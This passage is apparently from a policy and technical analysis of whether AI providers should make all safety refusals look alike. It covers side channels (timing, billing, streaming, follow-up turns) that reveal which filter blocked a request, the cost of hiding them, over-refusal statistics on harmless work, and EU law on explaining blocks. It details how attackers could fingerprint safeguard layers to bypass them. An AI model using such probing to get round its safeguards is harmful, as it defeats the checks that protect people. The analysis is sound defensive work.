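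Small advantages are also hard to rule out. In Sun and Xiao's tests, random noise alone could produce an upper estimate of 0.088 with 1,000 measurements of each kind, and 0.029 with 7,400 of each. If the trend continued, a provider would need roughly 60,000 of each to check for an advantage of 0.01.

### The signals to equalise

| Signal | How it reveals the layer | What the provider would have to do |
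|---|---|---|
| Wording | A filter's notice is usually fixed, while the model's refusals vary | Use the same kind of text for every block |
| Status codes and fields | Most services label filter blocks differently from model refusals | Return the same code and fields every time |
| Response time | The input filter can block a request before the model writes anything | Give every layer the same range of response times |
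| Token counts and charges | A block that comes after the model has written something can cost more | Report the same usage and charge the same price |
| Where a streamed answer stops | A partial answer shows that the request got past the input filter and the model | Show nothing until the last check is complete |
| Later turns | Some blocks affect the rest of the conversation | Treat the conversation the same way after every block |

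A developer's bill can reveal which layer blocked a request, even if the reply doesn't. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a developer pays only for the filter's check when the filter blocks a prompt, but also pays for the model's work when the filter blocks an answer. A provider could make all blocks free, but then attackers wouldn't have to pay for failed attempts. If it charged for every block as though the model had run, honest users would pay more when the input filter blocked them by mistake.

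Anthropic's billing credits can also reveal which safeguard blocked a request. When a classifier blocks a request, the refusal often includes a credit so that developers who retry on another model don't pay certain costs twice. A uniform refusal would need to include this credit every time or never. Usage limits can also reveal the safeguard if a blocked request uses more of a developer's quota when the model has run.

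A follow-up message may also reveal which safeguard blocked the previous request. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase a message that a classifier has blocked, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals will continue. It gives no such instruction for refusals that the model writes itself. So if a harmless follow-up is refused, a classifier probably caused the earlier block. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar leak in GPT-5, where a check that ran after the answer could cause blocks later in the conversation. To hide this difference, a provider would have to either make people start over after every refusal or always let them continue.

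### Having the model write every refusal

McKenzie and colleagues propose two ways to hide which layer blocked a request, but they tested neither. The first addresses wording. When a classifier blocks a request, the service would instruct the model to write a refusal and would send that refusal to the user.

Having the model write a refusal for each blocked request would replace the fixed notice with text that varies like the model's other refusals and takes a similar number of tokens to write. If a refusal takes a tenth as much computing as a full answer and classifiers block 1% of requests, these refusals would add about 0.1% to the cost of running the model.

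A model told to refuse may not write like one that refuses because of its training. Suppose the input filter wrongly blocks a question about which cleaning products not to mix. The model would normally answer it, so its refusal might be unusually vague or give an odd reason. A genuine refusal would probably mention cleaning products, but the model couldn't do that if the service didn't show it the question. If the service did show it the question, an attacker's text could influence the refusal, so the service would have to check the refusal too.

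The provider could instead replace the model's own refusals with the filter's fixed notice. It would then have to recognise those refusals, which is difficult when the model declines only part of a request. For example, the model might explain which products are dangerous together but not how much gas they produce. Replacing this reply with the notice would remove useful safety advice, while leaving it unchanged would show that the request had reached the model.

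Neither approach removes the difference in timing. An output block can't happen until the model has written at least part of an answer and the filter has checked it, so the refusal will usually arrive later than one that follows an input block.

### Running every stage

The second proposal is to send each request through the whole pipeline, even if the input filter has already blocked it. An input block would then no longer arrive early just because the service had skipped the model.

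The extra compute needed depends mainly on how many requests the input filter blocks. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and its input filter blocks 1%, or 10,000. If a full answer takes 1 unit of compute and each filter check takes 0.05, the service normally uses 50,000 units to check requests and 1,039,500 to write and check answers to the 990,000 that pass, for a total of 1,089,500. Running the model and the output filter on the other 10,000 adds 10,500 units, or just under 1%.

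Under the same assumptions, a service would spend about 0.05% more if its input filter blocked 0.05% of requests, and about 72% more if it blocked 44%, the share that Anthropic's early prototype refused.

An attacker could raise the cost by sending many requests that the input filter blocks. The UK AI Security Institute used about 800,000 queries against GPT-5's input filter. If the filter in this example blocked that many extra requests, running the other stages on them would cost up to 840,000, about three-quarters of a normal day's total. A provider would probably ban the account before it sent that many requests.

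The service would also generate harmful answers it could have avoided. It would discard them, but a bug might release part of one, much as the error in Anthropic's prototype let extra text through. The service would need to switch off an AI agent's tools during these runs so that the agent couldn't act on a request the filter had already blocked. Switching off the tools could change how long the run takes.

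Running every stage can also show an attacker how the model responds to requests that the input filter blocks, which an early block normally hides. If the service replies as soon as the pipeline finishes, a slow reply suggests that the model wrote a full answer rather than a refusal of a sentence or two. To prevent this, the provider has to control when the reply goes out as well as which stages run.

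### Waiting instead of computing

If the only aim is to delay early blocks, the service can wait before replying. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) uses this method to hide whether a service has reused stored work. It finishes the fast reply and holds it for as long as a slow one would have taken, while the processors move on to other requests. It delays the whole stream of text by the same amount, because if it held back only the first word, the rest would pile up and arrive in a burst.

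To make all blocks take the same time, a service has to delay refusals from its faster layers to match the slowest one. The delay affects only people whose requests are blocked, unless the service streams its answers.

Attackers don't need special equipment to measure these differences. Carlini and Nasr note that classical timing attacks often depend on microseconds, whereas a language model can take a fraction of a second to write one token. Sun and Xiao sent requests to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and could tell very long prompts from short ones by the time to the first token, with an advantage of at least 0.76.

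Suppose input blocks take 1 second on average and model refusals take 2 seconds. Individual times vary around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. An observer who averages several replies to the same request will identify the layer 95% of the time after about

(3.29 × *σ*/*Δ*)²

replies, where *σ* is the standard deviation and *Δ* is the difference between the averages. Here that is 2.7, so three replies are enough.

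Now suppose the service adds a random delay of up to 10 seconds to every block. This raises the standard deviation to about 2.9 seconds, and the observer needs 93 replies. With a better statistical method that gives more weight to unusually early and late replies, the observer needs only about 55. As in TLS, random delays slow the observer down without removing the difference.

The service could instead hold every block until a fixed time after the request. The observer then learns something only when a reply misses this deadline, and in this example almost all late replies are model refusals. The table combines these figures with the earlier example of an attacker who needs 300 attempts when the layer is visible and 1,000,000 when it is hidden.

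| What the service does | Average extra wait for a blocked user | Replies needed to identify the layer | Queries for 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 3 | 900 |
| Adds a random delay of up to 10 seconds | 5 seconds | about 55 | about 16,500 |
| Holds every block until 3 seconds | 1.5 seconds | about 100 | about 30,000 |
| Holds every block until 3.5 seconds | 2 seconds | about 1,700 | about 510,000 |

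The average waits assume that the two kinds of block are equally common. A fixed deadline is better than the random delay at hiding which layer blocked the request, with less than half the wait. Moving the deadline from 3 to 3.5 seconds helps a lot because it cuts the share of model refusals that miss it from 2.3% to 0.13%.

Real response times would make this harder because they often include a few very slow replies and depend on the request. An output filter that checks complete answers will take much longer to block a long essay than a short one, so a deadline that works on average may fail every time for long essays. In Sun and Xiao's replays of traffic, padding that kept every measured advantage to at most 0.10 added between 0.83 and about 2 seconds per request.

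A service could shorten the wait by sending model refusals as soon as they were ready and delaying each input block by a random time that made it look like a model refusal. Under Sun and Xiao's approximation, an error of *β* in the average time gives the observer an advantage of about 0.4 × *β*/*σ*. With a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, keeping the advantage below 0.05 means getting the average right to within about 60 milliseconds, even as the service gets busier or quieter.

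A delay that works on one machine may fail on several. Sun and Xiao tested a defence that ignored how the service assigns requests to machines, and they detected no leak on a single machine. When they added a second, idle machine, their upper estimate of the observer's advantage rose to 0.433, while a version that accounted for the assignment stayed at 0.074. Filters and models can also run on separate machines with separate queues, so a provider would have to test its refusals on the full service under realistic traffic.

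### Streaming shows text before the last check

Delaying a block doesn't hide which safeguard caused it if the user has already seen part of the answer, and removing that text from the screen doesn't change what the user has learned.

Amazon lets developers choose how to filter a stream. In the default mode, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the service holds each piece of text until the filter has checked it. In the other mode, it sends text immediately and checks it in the background, so harmful text may appear before the filter reacts. The default mode is safer, but it still reveals which layer blocked the response if the first few pieces pass and a later one doesn't.

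A service can hide where the block happened only by holding the answer until it is complete. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure normally returns no content for a filtered answer if the developer has turned streaming off. In chat, this would make every user wait. A model that writes 50 tokens per second takes 10 seconds to write a 500-token answer, while streaming lets the user start reading almost at once. If the filters block 0.05% of requests, the service would delay about 2,000 answers for every block it disguised.

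One compromise would be to delay only the beginning of each answer. A two-second delay would hide blocks in the first 100 tokens, but some blocks come much later, partly because of how developers train the filters. Cunningham and colleagues trained the first stage of Anthropic's newer system to classify a harmless opening as harmless, even if the answer later becomes dangerous. This prevents false positives, but it also means the user may have read several paragraphs before the answer contains anything the filter would block.

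Streaming causes a problem for model refusals too. The service would have to hold back a refusal until the common deadline. Because it can't always tell from the first few words whether the model is refusing, it would have to delay the start of ordinary answers as well.

Uniform refusals would be easier to build for batch jobs, in which a developer submits many requests and collects the results later. The developer doesn't watch the text appear and, if the service returns all the results together, can't time each one. The provider would still have to make the wording, response fields and charges the same for every block.

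### Cascades spend more time on suspicious requests

The low-compute first check and larger second classifier in Anthropic's newer system form a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a 2001 object detection system that used the same idea. Its first layer quickly rejected most parts of an image that didn't contain the object, leaving the layers that needed more compute for ambiguous cases.

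If Anthropic's previous pair of filters uses 100 units of compute, a single exchange classifier uses 150 and the production cascade uses 3.5. Nearly all of the cascade's compute goes to its second stage, which examines only about 5.5% of traffic. Running that stage on every exchange would therefore take about 64 units, or 18 times as much as the cascade uses now.

If the service waits for the second stage before it continues, replies to suspicious requests take longer, even when the requests pass. An attacker who gets a slow answer could infer that the first stage found the request suspicious, then look for a version of the request that gets a faster answer. Making refusals identical wouldn't hide this signal, because it comes from requests that the service answers. Cunningham and colleagues report how much computing the second stage uses but not how much it delays replies, so the size of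 this leak is unknown.

If a provider turned off streaming only for suspicious requests, an attacker could tell from the missing stream exactly which requests the first stage had flagged. About 95% of traffic would stream as usual, and the service would check the rest completely before showing anything.

The provider could hide the second stage by delaying all text, while still running that stage only on text that needs the extra check. If the second stage takes 0.3 seconds, the service could hold all text for 0.3 seconds. Every answer would start slightly later, but the service would keep nearly all of the computing savings from not running the second stage on everything.

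## What do legitimate users and developers lose when the layer is hidden?

When a safeguard blocks a harmless request, how the sender should change it depends on which layer blocked it. A uniform refusal hides this, so honest users have to guess too. They usually need only a few extra attempts, far fewer than an attacker, but these can look like an attack. Researchers may lose more, because they can no longer separate a model's behaviour from that of the filters around it.

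### Fixing one blocked question

A company's security team has found a suspicious script on a laptop. An analyst pastes it into the company's AI tool and asks how the script restarts after every reboot. The analyst needs the answer to remove the script, but someone writing malware might ask the same question.

If the input filter blocks the request, the cause may have little to do with the question. Anthropic warns that its weapons filters for Sonnet 4.5 react to anything that resembles an attempt to disguise a request. Its examples include encoded data, the long codes that identify versions of a program, and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) with complicated conditions. The analyst could remove an encoded passage from the script, or the tool's developer could simplify the system prompt. According to Anthropic, resending the request to the same model usually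 fails, but a different model can normally answer it.

If the model itself declines, rewording may help, but the assurance most people would add, that the work is authorised, may make a refusal more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation, in phrases such as "I'm on the blue team", and 11.6% of the rest. Students may have explained themselves more often when asking for something delicate, which could account for some of the gap. But when the researchers removed these phrases and tried the same tasks again, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of the refusals might have disappeared on a second try anyway, but the analyst should probably still leave the assurance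 out.

If the output filter blocks the answer, the question was acceptable but something in the reply, such as working code, was not. The analyst could ask how to detect and remove the script instead of asking for a line-by-line explanation. If the filter is wrong, the best remedy may be to report the error.

When all these blocks look the same, the analyst has to try each remedy in turn. If the three layers are equally likely to be responsible, and each has one remedy that works half the time and only on that layer, an analyst who knows the layer needs two attempts on average, and one who cycles through all three remedies needs five. Hiding the layer slows an attacker far more, because an attacker has to get past every layer, while a harmless request is usually blocked by only one.

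The extra failures can still cause trouble, because an analyst who rewords the same question four times looks much like someone searching for a gap in the filter. OpenAI may temporarily cut off access to its most capable cybersecurity models after too much suspicious activity. If a developer hasn't given each end user a separate identifier, the whole organisation can lose access. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar rule for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, under which OpenAI can send all of an account's requests to a less capable model after repeated flags.

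### The subject of a block can matter more than the layer

Some remedies depend on what triggered the block. Anthropic's category "reasoning_extraction" usually means the developer's prompt tells the model to write out its private reasoning, perhaps in a field called "reasoning" in the output format. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for these blocks, so the developer has to change the prompt. A developer who received only a generic refusal might spend hours rewording the user's question before suspecting the output format.

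Pierre-Yves (2025), a developer on Azure, reported in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* that the filter had blocked a French instruction to ask users whether they preferred the formal or the informal word for "you". The error message labelled the text "Sexual (medium)". He had already reworded his prompts, changed the system prompt, compared French with English, studied the logs and tried adjusting the filter. A Microsoft moderator suggested changing the severity setting for the relevant harm category and reporting the mistake.

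He knew the category and knew that generated text had triggered the block, but he still hadn't solved the problem. The absurd label did at least show that the filter was wrong and which setting to change. A uniform refusal could still include such a label.

Developers also need to detect refusals. A monitoring system that counts errors misses Anthropic's classifier blocks, so the company advises developers to record every refusal and every fallback separately. If a provider made filter blocks look like ordinary written refusals and removed the marker that identifies them, developers would have to run another program on the replies to guess which were refusals.

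An AI agent has even less chance to recover. Campbell and colleagues warn that a security agent might fail silently, leaving a system exposed while reporting its task complete. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that many of Claude Fable 5.1's refusals in September 2026 came partway through an analysis. In the median case the model had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands, and in 40% of these cases it had opened a biology data file. A developer could still see from the agent's log which step had failed, but with a uniform refusal wouldn't know whether the file or the model's response to it had caused the block.

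### How often do safeguards block harmless work?

Published refusal rates range from a few hundredths of a percent to more than a third, depending largely on who sent the test requests. Cunningham and colleagues set two filter designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. On live traffic, the same designs flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of queries.

Refusal rates are much higher in specialist work. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often models declined to judge harmless biological sequences when asked whether they were hazardous. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026, collects results from organisations that had trouble testing Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives a figure for ordinary use.

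| Model and safeguards | Test requests | Share blocked, refused or redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, weapons filters | A month of live queries | 0.05% |
| Claude Fable 5, all classifiers | Live sessions at launch | Under 5% of sessions |
| Claude Fable 5, all classifiers | Ten general tests used by Artificial Analysis | About 8% of tasks |
| Claude Fable 5, all classifiers | Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% of tasks |
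| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Harmless biological sequences | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Harmless biological sequences | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Harmless biological sequences | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompts from the cyber defence competition | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | Prompts from the cyber defence competition | 10.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompts from the cyber defence competition | 19.5% |

Only the sequence and competition rows consist entirely of legitimate work. The live figures also include justified blocks. The competition rows come from 2024 models and count vague answers as refusals.

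A low block rate per query can also mean a much higher rate per job. An agent may send 200 queries during one job, and if each has an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, about 1 job in 10 will run into at least one block.

Anthropic has been open about blocking useful work. At launch it deliberately sent most biology and chemistry requests for Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, and it called the safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal". In August 2026 it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). This suggests most of the earlier biology blocks had stopped work Anthropic was willing to allow.

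To discourage attackers, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before producing any output, but only in categories where it measures few false positives. In September 2026 these were "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction". It didn't charge for "cyber" or "general_harms", presumably because too many of the users it blocked in those categories were legitimate.

Security professionals had complained about this as soon as Fable 5 came out. cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026) reports that the model declined to review code or even help read a blog post. Security researcher Matt Suiche said asking for secure code could trigger a switch to the weaker model, and he suspected the filter looked for keywords. He still preferred that Anthropic start with strict safeguards and have the option to relax them later, rather than start with ones that were too loose.

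When a refusal comes without an explanation, people guess at the reason, as Suiche did about keywords, and such guesses can be hard to check. In the competition data, models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. But when Campbell and colleagues used those words and mentions of authorisation to predict refusals, their predictions were little better than chance. A numerical representation of each prompt's overall meaning predicted refusals much better, so removing a suspicious word may not prevent a refusal. These were the models' own refusals, and a classifier like Fable 5's may respond to different things.

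### Do explanations make refusals easier to accept?

Three studies since 2024 have asked people how they feel about different kinds of refusal. The first, by Wester and colleagues (2024), found that people considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones, according to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026).

In the second, larger study, *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people in the United States a total of 3,840 replies to requests that could be innocent or malicious. They told each participant to imagine a particular motive. Participants rated flat refusals worst. Refusals that gave a reason did better, especially on transparency, and so did offers of safer information. Among the alternatives to a full answer, participants most liked partial answers that gave general information without usable details. These lowered positive ratings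 by less than half as much as flat refusals did.

These partial answers were deliberately vague and included no notice that anything was missing. People may like them because they don't feel like refusals. An analyst who received one might mistake the general advice for a complete answer, be satisfied and leave the script on the laptop. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that a reply helped someone.

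In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared answers, some correct and some false. They varied the number of refusals, so that different groups saw none, two or four. Some refusals said only that the AI was unable to answer, while others added that it had found too little or conflicting information.

Adding a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale with two refusals, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 with four, and the smaller rise could have been chance. Even explained refusals satisfied participants much less than false answers did, although participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. The study found no sign that refusals changed how accurate people thought the system's other answers were.

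The result may not carry over to safety blocks, because these refusals were about missing information and their explanations gave people nothing to act on. A reason such as "the attached file triggered this block" might matter more, since the user could remove the file. Participants in Zheng's and Nahar's studies couldn't try again after a refusal. The studies measured satisfaction and plans to use the system again, so they can't show whether an explanation helps people get their work done. None of the three studies compared a refusal that names the layer with one that doesn't.

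### Test scores that measure the filter

A researcher who asks Claude Fable 5 a difficult biology question may learn more about its filters than about its knowledge. The testing company Vals AI recorded a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

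Neither number measures Fable 5's knowledge of science, because the first includes another model's answers and in the second, blocked questions count as wrong answers. The effect persisted in the next version. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the score on a test of command-line tasks fell from 85.02% to 79.03% when tasks completed with a fallback model's help were counted as failures.

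Evaluators can make these corrections only if they can see what happened. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the institute's testing software, can record the category of a refusal, stop a test when one occurs and list the model that answered each question. Without such steps, a refused task typically scores zero, "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". A uniform refusal with a clear marker would still let evaluators exclude blocked questions from a test of knowledge.

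The problem is worse for safety tests, where refusals are what researchers want to study. In the *BioFirewall* test, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to judge 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the harmless ones. The model seems to detect many toxins if each refusal counts as a correct warning, but its detection rate falls by about a factor of ten if refusals don't count. A refusal also doesn't show that the model examined the sequence.

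If the layers were hidden, an auditor also couldn't tell whether such caution came from the model or from a filter. The difference matters when the same model runs elsewhere without the filter. Anthropic offers selected organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. An auditor who mistook Fable 5's filter blocks for the model's own refusals would expect Mythos 5 to refuse far more than it does. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, two systems looked almost equally safe although only one had a working filter.

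Providers can also change a filter without changing the model. Someone who tested Fable 5 on biology in July and again in September 2026 would probably have seen fewer refusals. Without information about the layers, that person might have concluded that Anthropic had retrained the model, when it had loosened the safeguards.

### When a service switches models without saying so

Users have objected most strongly when a service hid the safeguard altogether. In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages to GPT-4o, a model many of them were attached to. lex-au dates the discovery to 27 September in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. OpenAI had posted on 2 September about using other models for conversations that showed acute distress, but users hadn't connected that post with what they were seeing.

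Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the routing the next day. He said it applied to single messages on sensitive or emotional topics and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", according to DigitPatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*. Users therefore had to suspect a switch before they could find out about it. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* noted that they also couldn't turn the routing off. OpenAI gave itself 120 days to improve the system, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*.

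Codex users had a similar experience in February 2026. In the discussion thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, one user posted a log showing that the older model had answered a request meant for the newer one. OpenAI's cybersecurity checks caused such switches. A post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes the company's plan to notify users in all versions of Codex and link to a page where they could verify their identity and regain access. By the end of April, Vaughan described a notice in the product as well as the model name in the logs.

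For a programmer, an unannounced switch can be harder to diagnose than a refusal. If a model returns worse code today than it did yesterday, the cause could also be the prompt, the project or ordinary variation in the model's answers. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers had the same complaint about Fable 5's hidden safeguard and worried that they had paid for deliberately degraded work. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by telling users more.

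A uniform refusal avoids this problem, since users can still see the block. But it is hard to combine with fallback models, which are often the quickest remedy for a false positive. Anthropic's notice of a switch reveals that a classifier acted. To keep the layer hidden, the provider would have to drop the fallback, conceal the switch or offer the same fallback after the model's own refusals. The last option keeps both the notice and the fallback, but it also sends every request that the first model refuses to another model, which might answer it.

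## Must a provider explain why a request was refused?

A provider usually doesn't have to explain a refusal if its chatbot has only declined to answer a question. The European Union imposes the broadest duty to explain, which mainly covers services that remove something a user posted or stored, or that suspend an account. A company that has this duty must tell the user which rule they broke, but doesn't have to name the filter that flagged them.

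### What Article 17 requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, is the EU's main law on online services that carry or store other people's content. Article 17 requires hosting services to give a statement of reasons to users they restrict. A hosting service, such as cloud storage, web hosting or a social network, stores information that its users provide, at their request.

The duty covers four kinds of restriction: removing, blocking or demoting content, stopping payments, suspending all or part of the service, and suspending or closing an account. It applies only if the company acted because something the user provided was illegal or broke the company's terms. The statement has to include:

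- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies
- the facts behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether someone had reported the content
- whether software detected the content or helped make the decision
- the law or contract term at issue, and why the content breaks it
- how the user can challenge the decision

The explanation must be as specific as reasonably possible, and specific enough for the user to challenge the decision. Only online platforms, which store users' content and also spread it to the public, must run a free complaints system in which qualified staff supervise the decisions. Their users can also go to an independent dispute body. Someone restricted by a service that only stores content may have to go to court.

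Article 17 has few exceptions. A company doesn't have to give a statement of reasons if it doesn't know how to contact the user, or if the content is deceptive bulk commercial material, such as spam from fake accounts. Orders from courts and authorities fall under Article 9, which has its own duty to give reasons. No exception covers explanations that would help someone get around the rules. A company could argue that such an explanation isn't "reasonably possible", but it would struggle to justify giving no reason at all.

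Article 17 also applies to "shadow banning", in which a platform makes someone's posts or account harder to find without telling them. In 2024 a court in Amsterdam ruled that X had broken the DSA by shadow banning Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, without giving him a proper statement of reasons.

### Does a refused question count?

Suppose a chemistry teacher in Lyon has published a custom version of a chatbot for her pupils. If the company takes her version down for breaking the rules, it has removed content she provided and must explain why. It is hard to see what the company has restricted if the chatbot only declines to tell her how fireworks get their colours, because her question is still in her chat history and the company has just declined to write something new.

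She could argue that the refusal suspends part of the service, but the argument is weak because she can ask another question straight away. It would be stronger if the company cut off her access to a model after several blocks, as OpenAI may do with its most capable cybersecurity models.

The table applies the wording of Article 17 to these cases and a few others, assuming that the chatbot counts as a hosting service.

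| What the company does | Is it a listed restriction? | Did the user provide the content at issue? | Does it owe a statement of reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disables a shared chat or a public custom chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes an uploaded file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blocks a question with an input filter | Doubtful | Yes | Probably not |
| Lets the model decline | Doubtful | Yes | Probably not |
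| Stops an answer with an output filter | Doubtful | No, the model wrote it | Very probably not |
| Cuts an account off from one model because of its prompts | Yes, if this suspends part of the service | Yes | Probably |
| Suspends an account because of its prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two filters differ because Article 17 covers only information that the user provided. If a court decided that the article applied to blocked questions but not to blocked answers, a company that explained only the refusals it had to would reveal which filter had blocked the request. It could avoid this by explaining both kinds of refusal.

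### ChatGPT is officially a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to come under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections, minors and fundamental rights.

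A service qualifies at 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

The designation doesn't settle whether Article 17 applies, because that article binds hosting services and the DSA doesn't specify whether search engines are hosting services. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that they are, and that ChatGPT is one too because it stores users' prompts and custom chatbots. They acknowledge that legal scholars haven't agreed on how to classify search engines.

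Their argument is convincing for saved conversations, which users expect to find later. It is weaker for a developer's API requests if the company deletes them soon after answering. The DSA's introductory text bases the classification on each service's technical functions, case by case, so a company's app could count as a hosting service even if its API does not.

ChatGPT's designation under the DSA may not even cover ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the designation rests on the search feature, although the Commission doesn't seem to have separated ChatGPT's functions. They think OpenAI may have to assess the risks of chat as a "related system". Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a local election, where the DSA should cover a request for the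 candidates' names but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for.

Stan suggests that calling ChatGPT a platform could have helped OpenAI, because platforms have some protection from liability for what their users upload. But the DSA limits this protection to information that users provide, so text the model writes probably wouldn't be protected, whether or not ChatGPT is called a platform.

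Other AI services are much smaller in the EU. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* counts users of its chatbot, Duck.ai, separately from users of its search engine. Duck.ai had about 0.6 million users in June 2026, far below the threshold for the strictest rules.

OpenAI doesn't appear to treat refusals as moderation. Its DSA report for 2024 lists closing accounts, disabling shared links, restricting custom chatbots and blocking search results, but not declining to answer. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company counted warnings to users as suspensions of the service. If a warning counts as a suspension, a blocked question might too, although OpenAI may have chosen that category only because it was the closest one on the Commission's form.

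When OpenAI acts against a user, it "may notify you with details and reasons", according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. Article 17 requires hosting services to give such notice.

The DSA requires disclosures about detectors in annual reports rather than in messages to individual users. Search engines, hosting services and other intermediaries, except small companies, must describe their automated moderation and give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. In its 2024 report, OpenAI said its filter on custom chatbots had improved by 42% over the previous version on one measure of accuracy, but a blocked user can't tell from this how often the filter is wrong.

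### Rules for businesses and for automated decisions

The EU's platform-to-business regulation of 2019 protects companies that sell through online marketplaces and app stores. If Booking.com restricts a hotel's listing, it must give the hotel the specific facts and the contract term behind the decision. It can withhold its reasons if another law forbids disclosure, or if it is removing a business that has repeatedly broken the rules.

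The regulation also requires platforms and search engines to explain what determines their rankings, but they don't have to disclose anything that would, with reasonable certainty, let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. This exception is the closest EU law comes to supporting the argument for uniform refusals, but it covers only explanations of rankings. Article 17 of the DSA has no equivalent.

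A developer who buys access to a model through an API probably can't rely on this regulation, because it covers services that connect businesses with consumers. It may not last long either, since the Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about some automated decisions. According to Data Protection Report, a legal blog, the right covers decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone, for example their finances or job. A single refused request would rarely qualify, but losing an account might. In a parallel case, the Amsterdam court found that X's restriction of Mekić's account affected him significantly because he used it for work.

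The leading case on how much to explain began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of their personal data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not meet this requirement.

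The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A credit applicant could use this information to correct a mistake, but an attacker would want the same information about an AI filter because it would show which change would get a blocked request through.

If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Member states can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right.

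The right may also affect companies that sell filters. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to deal with someone. A company that sells moderation scores could owe explanations if its customers automatically close accounts based on those scores.

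### The AI Act and US state laws

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly harmed by a decision that someone made using a "high-risk" AI system, such as one for hiring or credit. An ordinary chatbot refusal isn't such a decision.

A refusal could still lead to a decision about a person. Suppose a recruiter uses an AI tool to rank job applications, and a biology filter blocks a virologist's CV because it mentions dangerous viruses. The tool gives her no score, and the recruiter rejects her. The virologist could ask the recruiter to explain the AI system's role. If the AI provider's refusals all looked the same, the recruiter might not know that a filter was involved.

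In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither requires them to explain a refusal to a user. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required companies to give reasons when AI contributed to an unfavourable decision about matters such as jobs, loans or housing. Like the EU's AI Act, it concerned decisions that affect people's lives, not chatbot refusals.

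Texas passed a law in 2021 that requires large social media platforms to explain why they removed a post and to allow an appeal. It covers services where users communicate with each other, so it doesn't apply to chatbots. It isn't clear whether a state could extend such a duty to them. One federal appeals court upheld the Texas requirement, while another blocked a similar one in Florida because it burdened the platforms' freedom of speech too much. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without settling the question.

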